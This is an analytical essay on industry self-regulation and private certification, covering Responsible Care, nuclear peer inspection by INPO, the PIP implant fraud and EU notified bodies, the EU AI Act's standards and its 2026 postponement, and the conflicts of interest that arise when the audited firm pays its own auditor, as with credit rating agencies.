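In 1996 the association added a voluntary peer review. The reviewers looked at a company's management systems but did not measure its emissions or identify legal violations, according to an early draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013).

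### Free-riding

A programme like this is vulnerable to free-riding, which means sharing in a benefit without contributing to it. Every chemical company gains if the industry's reputation improves, but each has to pay for its own pollution controls. Companies can free-ride by not joining because, as Nash notes, non-members still enjoy many of the benefits of a trade association's lobbying. Companies can also join and do very little.

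Economists divide the problem inside a programme into adverse selection, in which companies with poor records join to look better, and moral hazard, in which members reduce their efforts because nobody is checking. King and Lenox add that a shared label can act as a "smoke screen" that makes it harder for outsiders to tell good companies from bad ones.

Other scholars expected informal pressure to be enough. The association held thousands of meetings a year, where companies could exchange technical advice and executives of poor performers might feel embarrassed. If this worked, members should have improved faster than non-members, and the worst of them should have improved the most.

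### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox tested these predictions with the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories report their own emissions. They studied 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in its branch of the industry. A plant that emitted more than its estimate got a poor score, and a company's score was an average of its plants' scores.

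Companies with poor scores and companies in dirtier branches of the industry were more likely to be members. From 1990 to 1996, members' scores improved more slowly than those of non-members, by about 0.045 standard deviations a year. King and Lenox checked whether companies changed after joining or leaving, and found no statistically significant effect. But few companies joined or left in those years, so this check could easily have missed an effect.

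King and Lenox also compared total emissions before and after Responsible Care began. From 1990, non-members' annual reductions increased by about 11 percentage points, while members' increased by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outsiders' attention to the companies that had not joined.

The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by almost half over the period, so the programme would have looked successful without non-members for comparison. There was a similar problem with 33/50, a government programme that asked companies to cut their releases of 17 chemicals. Coglianese and Nash (2008) report in *Government Clubs* that these releases fell by 55% between 1988 and 1995, but 28% of the reduction credited to 33/50 came before it started.

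Members and non-members may also have differed in ways that King and Lenox could not measure. For example, a company that struggled to reduce its pollution might have joined Responsible Care to get help, making the programme look less effective than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to remove this bias by using the fact that a company joins with all its plants at once. If local regulators in New Jersey pressed Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, Dow might become more likely to join, but the pressure should not directly change emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant's emissions did change, the programme would be a plausible cause.

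An early version of the analysis covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found no reduction in pollution per employee among members. In several of its calculations, members' air pollution per employee was 7–9% higher than that of comparable plants. The final analysis, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase would offset roughly four years of decline.

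The method assumes that a cleaner process developed at one plant does not make pollution cheaper to reduce at the company's other plants. This may not always be true, so the size of the increase is uncertain. But neither team found that Responsible Care reduced its members' pollution on average. In their early version, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger credited the programme with reductions at a small subset of plants, but a much larger subset had significant increases.

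The results for accidents were much better. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran counted accidents that killed at least one worker or put three in hospital. They compared 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001, again correcting for the kinds of companies that joined. Their main estimate was that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. When they matched each member's plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants.

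These estimates differ so much that the size of the benefit is very uncertain, but both suggest that the programme helped. This may be because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and brings immediate publicity, whereas routine emissions cost it little. A company might therefore follow the safety codes out of self-interest and neglect the pollution code.

### Compulsory certification

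In 2002 the association announced that outside auditors would have to certify every member. Andrew King's article *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) says a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in reforming the programme. The industry had also used the coming changes to answer its critics. When Lenox presented further research in 2002, an industry representative replied that a modern management system and a security programme with third-party verification had replaced the old codes (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)).

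Certification began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. Accredited auditing firms visited company headquarters and individual plants, and companies had to renew their certificates every three years. The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental and safety goals and measuring its progress, but they did not hold it to a particular level of emissions.

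In the published version of their study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared emissions at 821 member and non-member plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect of certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used the same approach for accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect.

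These results are disappointing for a reform meant to fix the programme's best-known weakness. An auditor who checks only that a company has a target and a plan can correctly certify a dirty plant. Certification may still have had some effect, especially on accidents, which are so rare that a modest improvement could go undetected.

### The laws on chemical accidents

Responsible Care did not keep Congress from acting on chemical accidents. The main federal measures after Bhopal were:

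- The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, which required emergency planning and created the Toxics Release Inventory.
- The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, which ordered OSHA and the EPA to write accident-prevention rules and created the Chemical Safety Board to investigate accidents.
- OSHA's process safety standard of 1992, which requires plants with large amounts of dangerous chemicals to analyse and control their hazards.
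- The EPA's risk management rule of 1996, which requires plants to plan for accidental releases, including the worst case.

Vidovic and colleagues cite an estimate that laws covered 13% of Responsible Care's activities in 1988 and 75% in 2002. Responsible Care's codes may have made these laws easier to accept by getting companies used to the procedures first. But legislators were responding to Bhopal too, so they could have set similar requirements without the codes.

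Some critics argue that Responsible Care weakened regulation. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite Michael Givel, who used previously confidential documents from the association to argue that the programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. This motive is plausible because the association was founded in 1872 to protect its members from harmful regulation, and it adopted the programme when it expected stricter rules.

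The evidence that Responsible Care weakened legislation is much thinner. It cannot have softened the 1986 Act, which came first. The 1990 amendments passed about two years after the association adopted the programme, but showing that it weakened them would require evidence that lawmakers dropped or diluted a provision because of it. In *Motivating Without Mandates*, Coglianese and Nash (2016) report a more general worry that voluntary programmes reduce pressure on politicians. Researchers have since tested this idea in experiments.

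The emissions data that the 1986 Act forced companies to publish also made it possible to evaluate Responsible Care. Without that data, outsiders would have had little to rely on except the members' assessments of themselves.

### The nuclear industry's inspectors

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. President Carter appointed a commission to investigate, and the industry formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the commission's advice, according to Claims Journal (2010). The political scientist Joseph Rees grouped the commission's main lessons into management involvement, shared norms, learning from experience and professionalism, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*.

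INPO is a nonprofit organisation run by the utilities for themselves. Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* reports that, around 2011, INPO inspected 104 reactors every 24 months, at 66 sites run by 26 utilities. The inspections focus on sharing safety knowledge and on peer criticism.

INPO does not publish the results, but it shows them to chief executives, who can act on them. In a closed session at a yearly conference, the executives see the plants ranked from best to worst (Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*). Those with plants near the bottom have to sit through this in front of their peers.

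The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can apply much stronger pressure. By 2000 INPO had twice chosen to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, according to King and Lenox. The NRC then did its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. INPO could therefore threaten a stubborn utility with a penalty it could not impose itself.

Insurers could add financial pressure by charging more to cover badly rated plants. Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010) reported that the White House commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill was considering an INPO-style body for offshore drilling that might give its evaluations to insurers and regulators.

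Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) called the transformation of nuclear safety extraordinary and the success of self-regulation surprising. The title refers to the utilities' belief that an accident at any one of them could ruin the rest, so even a well-run utility had reason to care about a badly run plant in another state. King and Lenox draw on Rees's work to identify three other conditions that helped INPO: there were few companies, regulation limited competition between them, and the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

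American reactors were running smoothly by the time StoneTurn (2011) reviewed the oversight of nuclear safety. Each reactor had an average of 0.36 scrams a year, or about one emergency shutdown every three years. The NRC rated 99% of its inspection findings green, the best category. But StoneTurn thought events such as scrams had become too rare to help much in predicting which plant would have trouble next.

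These figures also cannot separate INPO's effect from the NRC's, because the accident led to more regulation and stronger enforcement as well as to INPO, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes. Practically all the utilities joined INPO at about the same time, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with. They therefore have much better evidence that Responsible Care failed to cut pollution than that INPO made reactors safer.

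### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 the operator of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity in the steel lid of its reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked nozzles and corroded the lid, which is a vital barrier against the release of radiation. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, called it the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

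The corrosion had gone on for years. The plant had a programme for finding and cleaning up boric acid, but an NRC inspection team concluded that the operator had not carried it out effectively. Maintenance work had also failed several times to deal with signs of the leak.

A task force concluded that the near miss was preventable. The NRC's *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* reports that the owner, the NRC and the nuclear industry had all failed to follow up on relevant experience from other plants. This was a serious failure for an industry that had founded INPO partly to learn from such experience. However, the task force's finding did not single out INPO, and only two similar cases of corrosion had occurred before, both in 1987.

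The NRC did no better, having rated Davis-Besse in its top category just before the discovery. NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group, reports that cracked nozzles had already been found at every other American plant of the same type, so the NRC prepared an order to shut Davis-Besse for inspection by December 31, 2001. The owner, FirstEnergy, resisted, and the NRC let the reactor run until February 16. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the financial cost of a shutdown could influence the agency's headquarters staff, and it seems to have done so here.

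The NRC later said that the consequences would have stayed within regulatory limits if the corroded area had failed (NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*). But peer inspection and public regulation had both missed a dangerous problem for years. One near miss does not show that INPO was ineffective, since the system may have prevented others. Because of INPO's confidentiality, outsiders cannot easily judge whether it did, or compare INPO's ratings with the NRC's overoptimistic one.

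### Why the nuclear programme may have worked better

| | Responsible Care before certification | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | About 180 members, with many chemical companies outside | 26 utilities around 2011 |
| Who checked | The company itself | INPO's inspectors |
| Who saw the results | The trade association | Chief executives of the utilities and, in two known cases, the NRC |
| Strongest sanction | Expulsion, never used | A report to the NRC, which could close the plant |

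The programmes differ in all these ways at once, so two cases are not enough to determine which difference mattered most, though some explanations are better supported than others.

The number of companies plausibly mattered, but this is hard to test. The heads of 26 utilities can meet in one room and know whose plant ranks last, which is much harder for the heads of 180 companies making very different products. The nuclear industry was also more closely regulated and less exposed to competition, and either difference alone could explain its better results.

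Shared harm cannot be enough by itself to make self-regulation work, because chemical companies suffered from each other's accidents too. The harm may have been greater in the nuclear industry, where every plant needs the government's permission to operate. The oil spill commission wrote that an industry's reputation, and perhaps its viability, "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members" (World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*). King and Lenox add that a trade association can protect its members' reputation through publicity without making them pollute less.

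The regulator's role is the best-supported explanation, because the evidence for it goes beyond these two industries. Coglianese and Nash's review of voluntary environmental programmes found that the most effective ones depend on community pressure and a credible threat of regulation. Even then, the measurable benefits were usually small. Chemical companies also had regulators, but they sent their Responsible Care self-assessments to the trade association, and the industry had no arrangement like the one between INPO and the NRC. Davis-Besse shows the limits of this explanation, since a regulator is much less of a threat if it hesitates to shut a plant.

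Sanctions are hard to separate from the regulator, because INPO's strongest sanction was to involve the NRC. Responsible Care's experience after 2005 suggests that outside checks achieve little without penalties, but its auditors also did not check actual emissions. Audits that did might have reduced emissions more, even without new penalties. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Policing pollution*, a summary of research on Responsible Care, suggests that most companies may comply voluntarily only if someone forces the minority of free-riders to comply.

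The oil spill commission wanted drilling companies to set up a body like INPO, but not as a replacement for public oversight. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any new industry body would be in addition to strong federal regulation.

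## Europe's private certifiers, from breast implants to the AI Act

American nuclear utilities had their own inspectors, but a public agency also inspected their reactors and could close them. For many products, the European Union leaves checks before sale to the manufacturer or to a private certifier the manufacturer hires. One such certifier certified breast implants that turned out to contain industrial silicone. The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses the same system for high-risk AI.

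### Essential requirements and harmonised standards

Since 1985, EU product laws have set only "essential requirements", such as that a device must not endanger patients, and have left the technical detail to standards. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explained the procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Commission asks one or more of three private standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write a standard.
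2. Experts draft it, and anyone can comment on the draft during a public enquiry.
3. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Once this "harmonised standard" is published, authorities must presume that a product meeting it also meets the legal requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). A manufacturer may ignore the standard but must then show in some other way that its product meets those requirements.

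A harmonised standard is therefore optional but has more legal weight than an ordinary voluntary standard. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. If a published standard is inadequate, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission can withdraw the reference. In principle, this makes a bad standard easier to remove than OSHA's 1971 exposure limits.

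For many low-risk products, the manufacturer simply declares that they comply. Riskier products need a certificate from a notified body, which is usually a private company. A national government designates the body and notifies the Commission. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, and can pick one from another member state because the certificate is valid throughout the EU.

### Eight visits to PIP

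Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a company in southern France, made silicone breast implants. In 1997 it hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, as its notified body. Under the EU's 1993 directive on medical devices, TÜV had to audit PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and testing implants, and return periodically to check that PIP was following them. The directive allowed TÜV to visit unannounced and test products, but did not require it to do either.

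TÜV inspected PIP's premises eight times between 1998 and 2008, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Elisabeth Schmitt contre TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017). TÜV announced every visit in advance and never examined PIP's business records or had the implants examined.

PIP's paperwork described an approved medical silicone, but the company filled many of its implants with a much cheaper gel it made from industrial silicone. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted that staff had hidden the evidence from TÜV. PIP knew when the auditors were coming, so it had time to prepare. The French medical-device regulator discovered the fraud in March 2010, when it inspected the factory after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptured implants.

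An estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide received PIP implants, including about 30,000 in France, and thousands had them removed. A European scientific committee concluded in 2014 that the implants ruptured more often than others, but it did not find convincing evidence that they caused cancer or other serious disease.

### Was the certifier liable?

PIP became insolvent, so patients sued TÜV. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, had received her implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. She claimed €40,000, arguing that TÜV could have discovered the fraud by reading PIP's delivery notes and invoices. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU court what the directive required of a notified body.

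In *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations.

A weakness of this rule is that a certifier that examines less is less likely to find the evidence that would oblige it to examine more.

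The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect the people who use the devices, but it left national law to determine when those people could claim compensation. This sent the question of direct liability back to the national courts, as Palmer and Campbell (2017) point out in a note for lawyers, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*.

Those courts reached different results. The German court rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In France, a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013, but an appeal court overturned that decision in 2015. France's highest civil court set aside the appeal ruling in 2018 and sent the case to the Paris appeal court, which found TÜV negligent in 2021. A patient's chance of compensation from TÜV therefore depended partly on where she sued, and French patients waited more than a decade after the fraud came to light for the 2021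 ruling.

TÜV maintained that it was a victim of PIP's deception. Mas did set out to deceive it, and a French criminal court sentenced him to four years in prison for fraud in 2013. Yet certification of a dangerous product should catch at least some dishonest manufacturers. PIP also chose and paid TÜV, which gave TÜV a reason to avoid confrontation. But the directive required so little that even a certifier with no financial interest could have complied without ever testing an implant.

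### Stricter rules and too few certifiers

The EU replaced the directive with Regulation 2017/745, which began to apply in May 2021, a year late because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Under the regulation, several checks that TÜV had not carried out became compulsory. Notified bodies must now audit manufacturers of riskier devices at least once a year. They must also make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, during which they test a sample of devices or check the production process. For some high-risk implants, a panel of independent experts may review the notified body's assessment of the clinical evidence.

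The regulation also made it harder to become a notified body. Experts from the Commission and other member states now join the national authority in assessing each applicant, so a lenient government can no longer approve one by itself. But the manufacturer still chooses and pays its certifier.

All existing notified bodies had to reapply under these rules, and only about 20 had been approved by the time the regulation took effect. Manufacturers also needed new certificates, even for devices that had been on sale for years. By October 2022 they had submitted 8,120 applications, but notified bodies had issued only 1,990 certificates.

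The old certificates were due to expire by May 2024, and hospitals risked losing devices that nobody had found to be unsafe. In March 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for others, if manufacturers met certain conditions. The EU had corrected the main weakness exposed by PIP but had not ensured there were enough certifiers to do the extra work, so many devices stayed on the market with certificates issued under the old rules.

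### Who checks high-risk AI

The AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk in two situations. In the first, the system is a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and those laws require a third party to assess the product. In the second, the system has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, marking exams or assessing whether someone can repay a loan.

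For most of the systems in Annex III, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) assesses its own compliance. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, confirms that only the biometric systems in Annex III, such as those for facial recognition, can currently need assessment by a notified body.

| System | Who assesses it before sale | When the rules apply |
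|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems in Annex III | The provider, if it applies harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | December 2, 2027 |
| Other systems in Annex III | The provider | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | Depends on the law for that product; often a notified body | August 2, 2028 |

Article 43 of the Act, reproduced with the recent amendments in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets the rule for biometric systems. A provider that cannot use a harmonised standard, perhaps because none exists, must have its system assessed by a notified body. Once the standards are available, the provider can apply them and assess the system itself, so a private standard can replace private certification.

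Under the 2026 regulation, putting high-risk AI in a product does not automatically mean that a notified body has to assess it. The manufacturer can still rely on harmonised standards instead if the law on that product allows it. The regulation also moves machinery out of the main system, and the Commission will write AI requirements into the separate machinery rules.

The shortage of certifiers may recur for medical devices that use AI. Many of these devices already need a notified body, which will also have to understand AI. The 2026 regulation lets applicants seek approval under both sets of rules through a single procedure. Under certain conditions, it also lets existing notified bodies assess AI in the products they cover from July 27, 2026 until January 2028, about six months before the AI rules for products apply. Notified bodies will face the AI rules at about the same time as the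 extended deadlines for older medical devices.

None of this covers general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, which the Act regulates separately. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for them and was instead pointing their developers to a voluntary code of practice.

### The committee writing the standards

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021 to write standards for AI. National standards bodies appoint its experts. In early 2026, seven Commission officials were registered as observers, five of them from the unit supervising the AI Act. The observers explain the law and comment on drafts, but don't vote or write the text.

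Consumers, trade unions, small businesses and environmental groups each have an EU-funded organisation that follows the committee's work. The small-business organisation leads the working group for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* says that ANEC contributed to the committee's first finished standard from the start.

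Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the process. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents, and to make consultants name their clients.

The Commission replied that the work needs people who know how companies build AI, and that companies are the standards' main users. It said that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude all AI providers. It also cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts.

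The questionnaire is weak evidence of balance because it counted people without measuring how much time they spent drafting or whose text ended up in the standard. An "independent" expert may also be a consultant with clients in the industry. The Commission admitted that it held no official statistics, and that the committee's online platform showed only which national body had appointed each expert. However, Corporate Europe Observatory could not prove that particular companies controlled the text, because the records it would need are confidential. JTC 21's minutes are not public, whereas critics of the American exposure limits had committee minutes to work from.

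Money is another source of imbalance. The Commission gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade union organisation €366,000, but these grants cover all their standards work, from toys to machinery. The Commission acknowledged that both organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, has proposed a central hub to help civil society participate.

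BEUC and ANEC, two European consumer organisations, argue in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) that the AI Act blurs the line between decisions that belong in legislation and those that can go to standards bodies. Adding more consumer representatives would not resolve this deeper objection. A committee of engineers can reasonably decide how to measure a recruitment system's error rate, but how much higher that rate may be for women than for men is a question about fundamental rights that technical expertise alone cannot answer.

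In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, a decision of November 25, 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission meaningfully reviews the content of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to press the standards bodies to be more open and suggested several ways to do so.

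### Why the standards were late

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, and set a deadline of April 2025. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025.

The European Files, a policy magazine, notes that the Commission's request covered ten aspects of AI systems, including data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The drafters had to begin before the legislation was final, and the Commission issued an amended request in 2025 to match the Act as adopted.

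About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and also found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. Under their checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. These criteria are hard to meet for something like human oversight, which depends heavily on where people use the system.

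ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI. The Commission examined whether it could satisfy the Act's requirement for a quality management system and decided it could not, because the two had fundamentally different concepts of risk and different objectives. This decision probably caused delay, but it avoided OSHA's mistake of turning an available private standard into law without checking whether it was suitable.

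In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC let small groups of experts finish the most delayed draft standards and allowed publication without a separate final vote after a successful public enquiry. These changes made the process faster but gave outsiders fewer chances to influence the standards.

The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. It covers the quality management system of an organisation that provides AI (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It gained legal effect on October 14, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, 2026). The other standards were still in development that month.

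A quality management standard is useful, but it mainly covers a company's procedures. TÜV also audited PIP's quality system, and Responsible Care's auditors certified chemical companies' management systems with no discernible effect on emissions. The forthcoming standards on accuracy, robustness and data will have to cover the AI systems themselves more fully.

### A postponement with six days to spare

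Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply on August 2, 2026, and those for products a year later. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. Parliament approved the final text on June 16, 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, followed on June 29. The amending regulation is dated July 8 and entered into force on July 27, six days before the original deadline.

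The postponement is therefore binding law. It delays the rules for the uses in Annex III by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in products by a year, to August 2, 2028. The two main reasons given in the regulation are that the standards and other guidance were late and that member states were late in setting up enforcement authorities.

The delay will also have a permanent effect on some systems. If a provider lawfully puts even one unit of a system on the market before the rules apply, it can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline. The delay gives companies 16 more months to bring Annex III systems to market on these terms. Many systems may lose the exemption quickly because AI companies update their products often, but the exemption also gives companies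 a reason to avoid changing old designs.

### Did the law need to wait?

Delays at private standards bodies were one of the official reasons for postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules, which depended most on those bodies' work. Other parts of the Act took effect without any harmonised standards. Its bans on certain uses of AI have applied since February 2025, and its obligations for general-purpose models since August 2025. The regulation that postponed the high-risk rules also added a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect on December 2, 2026.

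But the Act did not require anyone to wait for the standards. Harmonised standards are optional, so the high-risk rules could have applied without them. The Commission could also have written "common specifications", its own substitute for missing standards, but in February 2026 it said it had no plans to do so and might issue guidance instead. The standards bodies missed their deadlines, but the EU's institutions decided how to respond, and some governments had fallen behind with their own preparations.

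There were good reasons not to apply the rules without standards. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy", but does not say what level is appropriate for software that marks exams. Each provider would have had to decide for itself, and national authorities could have disagreed. Large companies can pay lawyers to deal with that uncertainty much more easily than small ones. Clear standards are especially valuable for systems that providers assess themselves, because without them an authority investigating a complaint has little to compare the provider's assessment with.

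Standards could therefore make the law workable, but only if they contain requirements that a bad system would fail. A standard that requires a provider to choose its own accuracy target and document the choice would reduce legal uncertainty but do little for the people whose exams the system marks. EN 18286 deals with management, so it doesn't show whether the other standards will contain requirements that a bad system would fail.

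Some critics think the real problem is the Act's requirements. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments were mostly cosmetic and only bought the EU time. If Raposo is right, finished standards will clarify the obligations but not make them much lighter.

The new dates do not depend on the standards bodies. The Commission had proposed that the rules apply once it confirmed that standards or other support were available, and by the 2027 and 2028 dates at the latest. Parliament and the Council instead made the rules apply on those dates. If the remaining standards are not ready by December 2027, the rules for Annex III will apply anyway, unless the legislators postpone them again.

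## What happens when the audited company picks and pays the auditor

The breast-implant case leaves it unclear how much TÜV Rheinland's dependence on its client mattered. Credit ratings, company accounts and Indian pollution audits provide better evidence. In India, researchers ran an experiment that changed who chose and paid the auditors.

### How a lenient auditor wins clients

The audited party hired its auditor directly in every third-party audit market that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues knew of when they wrote *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Critics of some American AI bills object that developers would also choose their own verifiers.

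When clients can shop around for a lenient auditor, an auditor that wants to keep them has a reason to go easy on them even without a bribe, and it may not notice its own bias. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

Suppose a district has 100 factories that need a pollution audit every year, and 60 of them meet the legal limit. A factory that fails must run filters costing $5,000 a year. Two auditors each charge $1,000 per audit and start with 50 clients, 20 of them over the limit. The strict auditor spends $900 per audit on proper measurements. The lenient one passes every factory, so it skips the measurements and spends $200 per audit.

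| | Strict auditor | Lenient auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 50 clients, $5,000 profit | 50 clients, $40,000 profit |
| Year 2, after the 20 factories that failed switch auditors | 30 clients, $3,000 profit | 70 clients, $56,000 profit |
| Year 3, after the lenient auditor cuts its fee to $850 | No clients | 100 clients, $65,000 profit |

In the third year even the clean factories leave the strict auditor, because they can get the same certificate for less. The strict auditor cannot match the other auditor's $850 fee without losing money. All 100 factories now have certificates, and 40 are false. If each dirty factory does $20,000 of damage a year to people downstream, the total is $800,000. Filters costing $200,000 would have prevented that damage, but none of it appears in either auditor's accounts.

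Real markets do not always end up like this. Buyers may learn which certificates to trust, and Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. A regulator could also re-measure one in five factories, chosen at random. It would almost certainly find at least one of the 40 false certificates and could then take away the auditor's licence. But if the auditor had issued only one false certificate, the chance of finding it would be 20%.

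### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, with AAA usually the top grade. John Moody began selling ratings to investors in 1909. In the early 1970s the agencies started charging bond issuers instead, according to the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. Regulation (2002), a policy magazine, suggests that the main reason was cheap photocopying, which let investors copy ratings without paying for them. The bankruptcy of the Penn Central railway in 1970 had also made investors more nervous, so issuers were more willing to pay for a good grade.

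In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, gave the ratings more legal force. Its capital rule made brokers write down the value of risky securities, but by less if the securities had higher ratings. To keep brokers from relying on worthless ratings, the SEC accepted only those from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations".

The SEC did not publish criteria for recognition. It approved only four more agencies over the next 25 years, and mergers brought the number back to the original three by the end of 2000. The rule therefore increased demand for ratings and made it hard for new agencies to compete, but it provided no check on the ratings' accuracy.

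The weakness became obvious with mortgage securities, which give investors a share of the payments on a pool of home loans. Banks also repackaged pieces of these securities into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. The three largest rating agencies' combined annual revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007. Most of the increase came from rating complex products, according to a statement published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.

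Starting in July 2007, Moody's and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) downgraded the vast majority of their AAA mortgage ratings to junk, according to the Senate report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in its final report that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that internal documents showed both agencies had failed to act on their own warnings about the mortgage market.

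Issuer payment was probably not the only cause, since agencies had charged issuers for more than thirty years without a comparable disaster. *Ratings Reform* (2011), an article in the Harvard Business Law Review, also blames the lack of competition and the agencies' near-immunity from lawsuits. Many investors wanted AAA securities that paid slightly more than government bonds, so some buyers also benefited from generous ratings until the losses came. Charging investors instead of issuers would not have removed that pressure for generous ratings.

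Still, there is evidence that payment by issuers influenced ratings. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers paid and one that investors paid. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang, also cited there, found that within a single agency, the team monitoring existing CDO ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them.

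### Two reforms and a missing lottery

Congress first tried to increase competition. The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 set criteria for recognition and let the SEC supervise the agencies, but barred it from regulating how they rate. The SEC registered the first agencies under the Act in 2007, after most of the bad ratings had been issued, so the crisis was not a fair test of the reform.

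The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave the SEC more power over credit rating agencies, made them easier to sue and required federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules. The Senate had passed an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have created a board to assign an agency to each new complex security. Issuers would still have paid for the first rating but would no longer have chosen the agency. The final Act replaced the plan with a study, and the SEC never introduced the assignment system.

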